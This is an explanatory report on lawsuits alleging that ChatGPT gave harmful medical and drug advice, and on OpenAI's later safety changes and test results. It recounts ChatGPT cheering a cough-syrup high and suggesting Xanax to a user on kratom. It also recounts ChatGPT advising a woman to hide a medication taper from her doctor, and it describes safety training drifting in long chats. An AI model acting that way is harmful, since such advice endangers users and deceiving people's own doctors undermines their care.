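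These figures cover all of ChatGPT and include questions about insurance and bills. Fox News wrongly reported the 40 million as users of ChatGPT Health, a product OpenAI launched after publishing the number. Winters' complaint, published as Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, claims that hundreds of millions of people consult ChatGPT about health daily, but OpenAI's figure of that size is weekly.

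OpenAI first offered ChatGPT Health to a small group of users in a separate part of the app. On 23 July 2026 it opened the feature to all adults in the United States and merged it into ordinary chats. With users' consent, ChatGPT can now use their medical records and Apple Health data to answer almost any question, including which restaurant to choose. OpenAI called the model behind the paid version its strongest yet for health. It also warned that ChatGPT Health can "still make mistakes" and encouraged people to discuss medical decisions with their own provider.

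The timing of the nationwide release looked bad because Nelson's parents had asked a court ten weeks earlier to pause the product, and Winters had asked for the same thing the day before. But no court is reported to have ordered a pause, and OpenAI must have planned the release well before Winters sued.

The merger matters more than the date. A separate health section gives a company an obvious place to put warnings and stricter rules. Once medical records inform every chat, ChatGPT has more chances to detect that someone is taking a dangerous drug, which is a safety benefit. But its answers also become more personal, so people trust them more and the law is more likely to treat them as medical practice.

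### What the usage policies forbid

Since 29 October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have prohibited "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. When the new wording appeared, social media posts claimed that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health AI, replied that this was false and that the model's behaviour had not changed.

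He was right that the restriction wasn't new. The version in force when Nelson died already prohibited tailored medical advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it and the user disclosed that AI was involved. In October OpenAI merged three sets of rules into one list for all its products and dropped the disclosure requirement.

The rule makes good sense for a business. A company that builds a diet app on OpenAI's models should have a clinician check what the app tells people. The rule makes much less sense for someone like Nelson asking about his own body, because any tailored advice he got from ChatGPT would come from a model that OpenAI trains. If the company believes such advice needs a professional, it could train ChatGPT not to give it instead of forbidding customers to receive it.

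OpenAI could answer that tailored information, such as explaining a blood test to the person who took it, is different from tailored advice that requires a licence, such as prescribing a drug. The distinction is reasonable, and ChatGPT Health depends on it, because users connect their medical records to get tailored answers. But it doesn't help OpenAI with Nelson's last conversation, in which ChatGPT named an amount of a prescription drug for a symptom he had just described.

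### The claim that ChatGPT practised medicine

"If ChatGPT had been a person, it would be behind bars today," Turner-Scott said in a statement quoted by Bloomberg Law. Section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code makes it a crime to diagnose, treat or prescribe for an illness without a licence. Her lawsuit can't send anyone to prison, but it can use this law to support a negligence claim. California courts presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a safety law and caused the kind of harm the law exists to prevent, to someone the law protects. The defendant can then try to show that it acted reasonably.

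OpenAI's simplest reply is that software can't practise medicine and that nobody at the company treated Nelson. His parents can answer that OpenAI is responsible for what its product does, and that the licensing law would do little to protect patients if a company could avoid it by replacing the doctor with software.

It is also debatable whether ChatGPT was practising medicine in these chats. A friend at a party who suggests Xanax for nausea isn't usually practising medicine, and neither is a chatbot that suggests a playlist for a cough syrup high. The parents call ChatGPT both a "drug coach" and an unlicensed doctor, and evidence for the first description can weaken the second. The chats from Nelson's last night best support the medical claim, because he reported a symptom and ChatGPT recommended a drug for it.

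Even if OpenAI did practise medicine, its lack of a licence may not prove that it was careless. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman became paralysed after treatment by an unlicensed chiropractor. New York's highest court held that jurors could not infer carelessness from his lack of a licence, because a licence would not have made him any more skilful. They had to decide whether he had treated her with the skill of a competent practitioner. The case doesn't bind California courts, but OpenAI could make the same argument there.

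That standard might suit the parents. Their lawyer Matthew Bergman said in a Tech Justice Law press release that the legal consequences would be severe "if a licensed doctor had done the same". A toxicologist told SFGATE that he would never recommend another depressant to someone using kratom, so the parents have a good case that ChatGPT fell below a professional's standard, with or without a licence.

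The theory is still new. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) called a related claim about unlicensed psychotherapy, made in an earlier suit against OpenAI, "unconventional". But a San Francisco judge will probably have to rule on the theory, because more people are raising it. Winters did so in July. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) covers another suit, and Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes the same accusation in an October case.

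### The California law on AI that sounds licensed

Section 4999.9 of the same code, which covers AI and licensed professionals, is much less useful to Nelson's parents than its subject suggests. It comes from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025). California already prohibited unlicensed people from using titles and phrases that imply a medical licence, and the section makes those bans enforceable against companies that develop or deploy AI. It also bans AI systems and their advertising from using words that suggest a licensed human is providing the advice. Each use is a separate violation.

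The section therefore targets deception about who is giving the advice, as Orrick's *California Enacts New Restrictions on Deceptive Use of Healthcare Licensing Terms* (2025) explains. Calling a chatbot "Dr. Sam" could break it regardless of how good the advice is, and a chatbot that openly calls itself an AI could give deadly advice without breaking it. That may be why an analysis for the California State Assembly recorded no opposition to the bill.

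In the public excerpts of Nelson's chats, ChatGPT never claims to be a doctor or a human. The governor signed the bill in October 2025, more than four months after Nelson died, and it took effect the following January. Licensing boards enforce the section, which doesn't expressly allow private lawsuits.

His parents might get around the last problem through the Unfair Competition Law, which often allows private suits over business practices that break other laws. They would have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The section would help them more in arguing for restrictions on ChatGPT Health, which is still on the market, than in proving that OpenAI broke the law in 2025.

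### What a disclaimer can do when the answer is personal

OpenAI's disclaimer is a good answer to the claim under section 4999.9, because a company that repeatedly says its chatbot is not a doctor is hardly implying that it is one. The disclaimer is a much weaker answer to the other claims.

American law treats advice for one person differently from information for everyone. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court ruled for Christopher Lowe, who had kept publishing investment newsletters after regulators revoked his firm's registration as an adviser. He won because the newsletters were impersonal, meaning they weren't tailored to any reader's portfolio. The case concerned a securities statute, not medicine, but a court could naturally borrow the distinction. ChatGPT often gives general information too, but on Nelson's last night it was answering one person about what he had taken and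 how he felt, and a line in the terms of use doesn't make that answer impersonal.

A law California passed in 2002 lets unlicensed practitioners such as herbalists treat people if they disclose in writing that they are not licensed physicians and the client signs an acknowledgement. They lose this protection if they prescribe controlled drugs, recommend stopping a drug that a licensed practitioner prescribed, or wilfully diagnose and treat someone in a way that creates a risk of death. The legislature had human healers in mind, so the law probably doesn't cover ChatGPT. But it would be strange if a short notice gave a software company more protection than a herbalist gets from a signed form.

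OpenAI also cannot rely on its terms as a promise not to sue. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital made a patient sign away his right to sue for negligence before it would admit him. California's Supreme Court refused to enforce the release because people who need medical care are in no position to bargain. OpenAI would say that it runs a chatbot, not a hospital, and that anyone can stop using it. That distinction is fair, but it gets harder to draw as the company connects ChatGPT to patients' records.

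The disclaimer still has value as a warning. Jurors could reasonably expect an adult who has read "not a substitute for medical care" to be more careful, and reduce the damages accordingly. But users may still follow the specific advice ChatGPT gives after a general warning. If a pharmacist has a sign telling customers to consult a doctor, and then tells one of them how much Xanax to take for his nausea, the customer will probably follow the pharmacist's advice.

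### The Mount Sinai study of ChatGPT Health

A product that supports medical care should at least detect when someone needs that care urgently. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested whether ChatGPT Health could do so soon after it launched, and published their results in *Nature Medicine* on 23 February 2026. This is the outside study EMARKETER cited in its coverage of the Nelson suit.

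Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a study in which clinicians wrote 60 cases across 21 specialties, from minor complaints to emergencies. Three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each case was. The researchers then ran every case under 16 conditions, which varied details such as the patient's race and gender, whether they lacked insurance, and whether someone played down the symptoms. They compared the 960 responses with the physicians' judgement.

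ChatGPT Health failed to send the patient to the emergency room in 52% of the responses where the physicians thought it necessary, according to Healthcare Brew. It did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but badly on worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. Similarly, ChatGPT warned Nelson that sedative mixtures stop people breathing and later suggested Xanax.

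The tool also overestimated urgency. It told 64% of the non-urgent patients to do things like book an appointment when they only needed to rest at home, though it never sent a patient without an emergency to the emergency room. Both kinds of error lead to the same advice, to see a doctor at some point. That advice sounds responsible and is consistent with a disclaimer, but it is dangerous for someone who is about to stop breathing.

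The crisis alerts were even less reliable. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner for the 988 suicide and crisis line when a user is at high risk, but the banner appeared in only four of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, called the alerts "inverted" because they appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when someone described how they planned to hurt themselves.

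OpenAI rejected the results. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and gave a misleading picture of real-world performance. She has a point, because in a real conversation a good chatbot can ask about whatever the patient left out. The headline failure rate also depends heavily on which emergencies the clinicians chose, since the 960 responses came from only 60 cases. If ten of those cases had been emergencies, for example, one that ChatGPT Health always got wrong would have added ten percentage points to the rate.

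The researchers responded to this kind of criticism in the paper. They had given the tool clean clinical information, and they thought it unlikely to do better with the incomplete descriptions that ordinary people type. Nelson's last question supports their view, because he didn't mention alcohol and ChatGPT didn't ask about it. Being able to ask follow-up questions makes a chatbot safer than the study suggests only if it asks them.

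The study doesn't show how ChatGPT would answer Nelson's questions today. The researchers tested one version at one time, before OpenAI moved ChatGPT Health to a newer model, and they left medication safety for future work. But their results support the parents' demand for independent testing. Ashwin Ramaswamy, the lead author, told Fox News that "no independent body evaluates these products before they reach the public". OpenAI can object to the study's design, but a better study could settle the matter only if someone other than OpenAI ran it.

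### How OpenAI answered Winters and the Wan family

OpenAI has had two more prominent chances to explain its disclaimer since Nelson's parents sued. Winters, who is 55, had seen doctors for years, but he says they mostly dismissed his symptoms. He turned to GPT-4o, and later uploaded X-rays and lab results. He alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed him with a nervous system disorder and advised him to stay in his recliner and move as little as possible. In July 2025, he nearly died from blood clots in both lungs, hours after ChatGPT told him that tenderness in his groin was not dangerous. He says his doctors told him that his immobility probably caused the clots.

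Winters's complaint contains the best evidence so far on whether ChatGPT kept giving its own disclaimers. In October 2024, when he asked why his thigh went numb, ChatGPT told him it was important to see a healthcare provider. In February 2025, when he asked about a prostate test, it interpreted the result without that advice and offered to help with a treatment plan. Winters alleges that the disclaimers became rarer as his conversations with ChatGPT grew longer. Two examples chosen by his lawyers can't establish a trend, but anyone with the full logs could check by counting the disclaimers.

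Pusateri's reply to Winters was firmer than the statement about Nelson. He told CBS News that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should ever rely on it in place of professional care, diagnosis or treatment. He also said it was misguided to blame chatbots alone when something goes wrong with a person's own care, and that doing so could keep people from useful tools. In May OpenAI hadn't blamed Nelson. The reply to Winters is closer to the comparative fault argument that the company is likely to make in court, although "alone" is CBS News' paraphrase and may not be Pusateri's word.

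The next day OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to every adult in the country. Most people who upload a test result want to know what is wrong with them, so inviting people to share their medical records is in tension with telling them not to use ChatGPT for diagnosis, even if the two positions don't strictly contradict each other.

The October case is harder for OpenAI. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had epilepsy and was losing her job at Amazon. With job interviews ahead, she worried that her seizure medicine was slowing her speech. Her parents allege that in January 2026 GPT-4o drew up a plan for her to stop taking it, later sped the plan up, and told her that her symptoms were part of recovery. She died in February, and a medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

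OpenAI will be able to dispute what caused Wan's death. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she had been having near-daily seizures since about 2021, and people with frequent seizures already face a higher risk of this kind of death. But *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the level of the medicine in her blood was far below the laboratory's stated range.

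The disclaimer fits Wan's case very badly. She raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times, according to New York Times reporting summarised in WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026). ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but usually it did not. Before an appointment on 29 January, it allegedly advised her not to tell her doctor about the taper, and afterwards praised her for declining a blood test that would have revealed it. If that is true, ChatGPT was a poor substitute for medical care and also helped her hide the taper from her own doctor.

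Pusateri called Wan's death "incredibly heartbreaking" and said she had used an older version that was no longer available. He had said much the same about Nelson, but the timing is very different. Wan died on or about 12 February, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o on the 13th. The model was still available when she allegedly followed its plan, and SFGATE had published its investigation of Nelson's death before that plan began.

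## What OpenAI has changed in how ChatGPT handles drugs and medical risk

OpenAI has revised ChatGPT's safeguards many times since Nelson began asking it about drugs. Most of the changes it has described publicly are about suicide, self-harm, violence or delusions. Some of the others should affect answers about drugs, but the only one that expressly mentions drug misuse is for users under 18.

### The Model Spec on drugs

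The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The blogger thezvi writes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that one reason to publish such a document is to let people tell whether a response was intended. That matters here because Nelson's parents claim that ChatGPT was working roughly as OpenAI designed it.

OpenAI published the first draft on 8 May 2024, five days before it released GPT-4o. According to PPC Land, the parents say ChatGPT stopped refusing because OpenAI instructed it in this document to "inform, not influence" on topics including drug use, and not to try to change anyone's mind.

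The phrase is real, but the parents read too much into it. It comes from a guideline on opinions and disputed facts in OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), which doesn't mention drugs. In the guideline's example, a user believes the Earth is flat, and the model should give the scientific consensus and then accept that the user can believe what he likes. The same draft had a rule against promoting or facilitating illegal activity, and OpenAI ranked its rules above guidelines of this kind.

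The timing doesn't fit well either. OpenAI wrote in the draft that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts of the draft came from documents already used in training. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) describes the Spec as a mixture of existing documentation and work in progress for future models. GPT-4o therefore can't have learned the phrase from the finished draft. Its trainers may have followed an older guideline with the same idea, but that guideline may also have applied to the model that refused Nelson in April 2024.

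The parents could argue, more modestly, that a model that has learned not to persuade people may be slow to tell a user he is making a dangerous mistake. On 17 May 2025 Nelson said he didn't want to hear about the dangers, and ChatGPT reassured him. But the guideline can't explain why ChatGPT wrote "Hell yes" to his plan to get high on cough syrup. Cheering someone on is a way of influencing him, so GPT-4o broke the guideline in that chat.

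OpenAI's wording on drugs became stricter while Nelson was still using ChatGPT. In the first draft of its Model Spec, the rule on hazardous information covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In February 2025 OpenAI extended the rule to illicit activities generally and added an example about making methamphetamine. It presented that version mainly as a step towards openness. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) promises freedom to explore and debate "without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails against real harm.

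The version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), has four rules that bear on Nelson's chats:

- The model should not give "detailed, actionable steps for carrying out activities that are illicit". It may describe methamphetamine and its dangers, for example, but not give a recipe.
- It should refuse to help when a user indicates illicit intent, and should never encourage illicit behaviour.
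- It should avoid "advice that if improper could result in immediate physical harm".
- On medical questions, it should inform the user without giving definitive advice that a licensed professional should give.

The rule about immediate physical harm fits Nelson's last conversation best. It applies whether or not the drugs are illegal, which matters because kratom is legal in much of the United States. Suggesting an amount of Xanax to someone who has just taken kratom is clearly advice that can injure them if it is wrong. OpenAI also gives this rule its highest rank, so a user can't switch it off by telling ChatGPT to skip the warnings.

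The February 2025 version, from three months before Nelson died, already had all four rules in some form. OpenAI therefore had rules against much of what ChatGPT told him that spring, but its models did not follow them reliably. OpenAI still admits in the document that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so a stricter rule is only weak evidence of safer answers.

The October version of the rules also has no drug example about a person who has taken something and feels ill. One of its drug examples is about making methamphetamine. In the other, the model is asked to translate a question about where to buy cannabis, and it should simply do so. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI promises "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information", which could well include a warning that two drugs are dangerous together, but it gives no example of where such a warning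 turns into coaching.

Nelson's parents want ChatGPT to end conversations automatically during a medical crisis, which conflicts with OpenAI's rule that in mental health discussions the model "should never change or quit the conversation". OpenAI wrote the rule for people in despair, who might otherwise feel abandoned. Someone who is overdosing needs medical help more urgently than conversation, but he may also need the chatbot to keep telling him to call an ambulance.

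The latest revision in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, from 18 August 2026, covers teenagers' relationships with the chatbot, questions that rest on false or unsupported premises, and honesty about what the model can do. OpenAI's summary mentions no change to the rules on adults and drugs. The guidance on premises could still help, because Nelson's last question assumed that a little Xanax might be a reasonable treatment for nausea from kratom.

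### Safe completion

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models largely to judge whether a request looked harmful and then either answer or refuse. The decision depended a lot on how the user worded the request, as when Nelson changed "high dose" to "moderate amount".

With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI switched to an approach it calls safe completion, which focuses on the safety of the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes two stages of training. The model first learns from examples to reason through OpenAI's safety policies before it replies. It then practises on many requests, and a grading system rewards helpful answers and penalises unsafe ones in proportion to how dangerous they are. The system also rewards indirect help, such as suggesting a safer alternative.

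Suppose, to simplify, that the system scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores to get a reward. A flat refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.2. Dangerous instructions would score 0 for safety, so their reward would be 0 however useful the user found them. An answer that leaves out the dangerous part and helps with the rest might score 1 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.7. Over many rounds of training, the model learns to produce answers of this last kind.

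Suppose someone at a party asks how many of a friend's sleeping pills to take to get high, and how to tell whether the friend, who has already taken some, needs an ambulance. The model should refuse to give a number but fully answer the question about the friend, because a flat refusal would withhold advice that could save the friend's life. It should tell the person to call an ambulance immediately and stay with the friend if he can't be woken, is breathing slowly or has blue lips.

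OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, an older model trained to refuse. According to the paper, GPT-5 was more helpful, was safer on "dual-use" requests, where the same information can help or harm, and made less severe mistakes when it did fail. OpenAI reported the same pattern in its GPT-5 system card but gave no separate result for drugs. In September 2025, it made safe completion the standard style of refusal in the Model Spec.

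Safe completion covers drug use in principle, and it addresses a weakness seen in Nelson's chats. He often presented his questions as curiosity, which should matter less if the model is judging its own answer. But advice that is doubtful for a sober person can kill someone who has been drinking, and a grader unaware of the alcohol might treat it as a minor error. A model trained this way still has to ask what else the person has taken, or remember what they have already said.

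### The admission about long conversations

OpenAI published a blog post about people in crisis on the day in August 2025 that Adam Raine's parents sued the company, as Bloomberg Government noted. In the post, OpenAI admitted that safety training can weaken in long conversations. It gave an example about suicide, in which ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

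The post didn't explain the weakness in technical detail, but several causes are plausible. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so if it has been accommodating for hours, another accommodating answer fits the pattern. Training may also contain relatively few very long conversations, which gives the model less practice at staying cautious in them. An early warning may also have dropped out of the context window. OpenAI explains in its October 2025 Model Spec that ChatGPT keeps the newest and most relevant parts of an overlong conversation, and that the user may not know the rest is gone.

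The Model Spec also has a rule against this sort of drift, under which the model should not let its own previous messages influence how it interprets its most important rules. This is the right principle for a conversation like the ten-hour chat of 17 May, but a model that drifts from its safety training in long chats could drift from this rule too.

OpenAI's admission was about safety training in general, so it should apply to drugs as much as to suicide. The company's later tests of long conversations are narrower.

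### The October 2025 update

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the faster version of the model that ChatGPT used for most conversations, to recognise distress better. ChatGPT had been sending sensitive parts of conversations to slower reasoning models. After the update, it sent them to GPT-5 Instant if the user was on a model without extended reasoning. OpenAI said it made this change because the faster model now performed "just as well".

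OpenAI published its measurements three weeks later in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had written ideal answers, rated the models' answers or given general guidance. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in three areas, which it used to train and grade the model.

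| Area | Estimated fall in poor responses in real use | Fall compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Automated test score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The headline claim that the new GPT-5 gives 65% to 80% fewer poor responses is relative to the 15 August version, not the model Nelson was using. The comparison with GPT-4o is more relevant to him, and it shows a smaller improvement. Clinicians found that the new model gave roughly 40% to 50% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in these deliberately difficult conversations. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so there is some doubt about what counts as a good answer.

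OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations it chose because models were likely to fail in them. The published comparison covers requests for suicide or self-harm instructions, so it doesn't directly address the August admission or show whether ChatGPT stays cautious after ten hours of questions about Xanax.

None of the three areas is drug use. The work on emotional reliance is the most relevant to Nelson's case, because his mother said he seemed to think of ChatGPT as his best friend. A less intimate chatbot might have had less influence on him, but it could still have given him the wrong medical advice.

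OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* includes a test of requests for help with illicit but nonviolent acts, probably including some about drugs. The score rose from 0.720 to 0.800, so the failure rate in these hard cases fell by a bit less than a third, from 28% to 20%. The failure rate on mental health fell by about nine tenths, from 72.7% to 7.4%. The update evidently helped most in the areas OpenAI was working on.

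### Protections for teenagers

In autumn 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let parents link their account to their teenager's and change some settings. Parents can't read the teenager's conversations, but in rare cases OpenAI may notify them if its systems and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress.

On 18 December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec, this time mentioning drug use explicitly. According to the release notes, the model should refuse to take part in "substance misuse" or any effort to conceal harm, and should encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* adds that teenagers' safety comes first, even when it conflicts with other goals.

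OpenAI turned this into a separate version of ChatGPT on 18 August 2026. Users are placed in it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the software estimates they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The following month, OpenAI reported in the GPT-6 Astra system card that the model applies stricter limits to teenagers on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. This was one of Astra's biggest improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol.

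None of these protections existed when Nelson died, and he would have been too old for them even at 18, when he asked his first reported question about drugs. The age estimate might have mistakenly put him in the teenage version because he was a student who used ChatGPT for homework and chatted late at night, but it would be odd to count such a mistake as a safeguard for adults.

The cut-off at 18 makes sense for many topics but is a poor fit for drugs. California doesn't let 19-year-olds buy alcohol, one of the three substances that killed Nelson, and students often experiment with drugs after they leave home. A 17-year-old who asks for help with a cough syrup high should now get a refusal and a suggestion to talk to a parent. The rule that names substance misuse and the parental alerts both stop applying when he turns 18.

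### Tone and trusted contacts

Two smaller updates in March 2026 concerned how ChatGPT keeps conversations going. On 3 March, OpenAI said that GPT-5.3 Instant had fewer unnecessary dead ends and caveats. On 16 March, it reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as endings that begin with "If you want".

The second change is relevant to the parents' claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to prolong conversations, since fewer offers to "troubleshoot further" might make it easier for a user to stop and get help. But OpenAI presented the change as an improvement in tone, and gave no measurements and no health examples. Cutting caveats could also be dangerous in a conversation about drugs if the model drops vital ones along with irritating ones.

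On 28 April 2026, OpenAI said in *Our commitment to community safety* that a "trusted contact" feature for adults was coming soon. A user would name someone for ChatGPT to notify when the user "may need additional support". OpenAI didn't say whether this would include an overdose. The post is mostly about violence, with a shorter passage on distress and self-harm.

This idea might have come closest to helping Nelson. If he had named his mother as his contact, and if a "Xanax overdose emergency" had triggered an alert, she would have known about it two weeks before he died. But a 19-year-old hiding his drug use may not choose the person most likely to stop him, and an alert meant for suicidal users might not go off when someone only wants to know whether a symptom is normal.

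### The update of 14 May 2026

Two days after Nelson's parents sued, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had become better at noticing danger that builds up over time. The update was probably not a response to the lawsuit, because OpenAI had already said in a post on 28 April that it had strengthened how ChatGPT recognises warning signs in long conversations, and that it would share more "in the coming weeks". Training and testing would also have taken much longer than two days. The lawsuit could have affected when OpenAI published the announcement, but nothing public suggests that it did.

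OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes two changes. First, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to reconsider an ordinary request in light of what the user said earlier in the same conversation. For instance, asking when a colleague leaves work is usually harmless, but not if the user has been describing how he wants to hurt that colleague.

The other change, safety summaries, gives ChatGPT context from earlier conversations, without which it could miss a warning from the day before. A model trained in safety reasoning now writes short, factual notes about conversations that raised a serious concern. If a later chat seems to involve such a concern, ChatGPT can use the note to decide whether to calm the situation, withhold details or suggest something safer.

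OpenAI intends the notes for rare, high-risk situations. It keeps them only for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They are not supposed to personalise its answers or serve as long-term memory. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much of the past it should cover and how long ChatGPT should consider it. In its announcement, OpenAI does not specify how long it keeps the notes or whether users can read and correct them.

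In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Both sets of tests used difficult cases that OpenAI designed itself.

The company left out the starting rates, so the gains are hard to interpret. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. The natural reading is that the share of safe responses grew by half. In that case, the earlier share was at most two thirds, because a higher one would have grown past 100%. So ChatGPT was probably mishandling at least a third of these long conversations about suicide and self-harm before the update, and it may still be mishandling many of them.

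OpenAI also tested the notes, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. The accuracy score is good but leaves room for mistakes, and a false note could make ChatGPT withhold useful information from someone who isn't in danger. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the notes, so the system doesn't seem to make ChatGPT noticeably worse for most people.

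The most important sentence for Nelson's case is near the end of the post, where OpenAI wrote, "Today, this work focuses on self-harm and harm-to-others scenarios." OpenAI said it might later explore similar methods for biology and cyber safety, but it did not mention drug use as a current or possible future focus. The post describes the company's work on "acute scenarios" as including suicide, self-harm and harm to others, which gives some idea of what it meant by "acute situations" in its reply to the lawsuit two days earlier.

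The system might still have caught some of what happened to Nelson. A very large number of Xanax tablets can look like a suicide attempt, so the system could have written a note about the 17 May chat. It isn't known whether that note would have been kept for two weeks. ChatGPT would then have had to connect it to a question about nausea from a user who showed no sign of wanting to die, and OpenAI hasn't said that it trained the model to do that.

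This is frustrating because the method is well suited to conversations about drug use. ChatGPT's ordinary memory had already recorded Nelson's drug problem, and a safety summary could have used that fact to make ChatGPT's answers more careful. To extend the system to drugs, the model would have to distinguish a person at risk from a nurse or a novelist, but OpenAI has already had to deal with that problem for suicide.

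### What the system cards report about illicit drugs

The GPT-5.6 system card, published in July 2026, has no separate score for drugs. Its nearest category is again nonviolent illicit behaviour, in which OpenAI tested seven models on difficult conversations based on real ones:

| Model | Share of responses that did not break OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 99.3% |
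| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.3% |

These scores are much higher than GPT-5's 80% in October 2025, but OpenAI warns against comparing results from different cards because its policies, test questions and graders change. The models in this table score almost the same. They all seem good at refusing plainly illicit requests, but the category combines drugs with other offences, so the scores could hide a weakness in one of those areas.

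The test also has little to do with Nelson's last question. Its graders check whether an answer breaks OpenAI's policy, not whether it is medically sound. Xanax is legal with a prescription, so a question about using a small amount for nausea might not count as illicit. HealthBench assesses medical quality, but only for a single reply at the end of a conversation.

OpenAI also runs a test that is closer to ordinary use. It has a new model rewrite the final reply in past conversations from users who allow this, then labels the new replies automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* describes an earlier form of the test. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the test predicted about as many policy violations overall as for GPT-5.5. The only statistically significant changes were an increase in prohibited sexual content and a fall in bad responses about mental health, from 0.03% to 0.02%. Because the new model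 sees the earlier messages, the test could show whether it corrects a predecessor's bad advice about drugs. OpenAI hasn't published such a result.

The GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026 reports further progress in handling danger that builds up gradually. OpenAI tested the model with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations, and found significant gains. But the tests again covered self-harm and violence, the same two areas as the safety summaries the company had announced four months earlier. Astra can also become more cautious with users whom OpenAI has flagged as high-risk, which the card describes as a defence against dual-use risks, not as a way of protecting users from themselves. By early December, no result on illicit drugs had appeared for GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November.

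A test that matched Nelson's case would not be especially hard for OpenAI to build, because it already runs mental health tests with simulated users who put pressure on the model. The new test would simulate a user who talks about drugs over several weeks, dismisses warnings and then reports a symptom without mentioning that he has been drinking. Graders would check whether the model asks about other substances, refuses to suggest an amount to take and tells him when to call an ambulance.

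The table lists the main changes by date. "Indirectly" means that a change should affect some answers about drugs, but OpenAI has not published separate results for those answers.

| Change | Date | Does it cover drug use? |
|---|---|---|
| First draft of the Model Spec | May 2024 | Indirectly, through a rule against facilitating illegal activity |
| Broader Model Spec rule on hazardous information | February 2025 | Partly; the example is about making drugs, not taking them |
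| Safe completion, introduced with GPT-5 | August 2025 | Indirectly |
| Parental controls | Autumn 2025 | Not expressly; alerts are for acute distress, and only for teenagers |
| GPT-5 update on distress | October 2025 | No; it covers psychosis and mania, self-harm, and emotional reliance |
| Model Spec principles for under-18s | December 2025 | Yes, but only for ages 13 to 17 |
| Fewer teasing offers in GPT-5.3 Instant | March 2026 | Indirectly at most |
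| Trusted contact for adults | Announced April 2026 | Not stated |
| Better use of context, and safety summaries | May 2026 | No; they cover self-harm and harm to others |
| ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | Yes, through the under-18 principles |
| Latest listed Model Spec revision | August 2026 | No change on drugs mentioned |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Indirectly for adults; stricter limits on age-restricted goods for under-18s |

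## Whether a chatbot should refuse questions about drug use

Nelson's parents want ChatGPT to refuse questions about illicit drugs, while OpenAI trains it to withhold the unsafe part of an answer and give the rest. Harm reduction workers also favour a partial answer, though some would never advise on how much to take. Rob Eleveld, who runs the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, thinks only licensed, tightly controlled tools should handle the subject.

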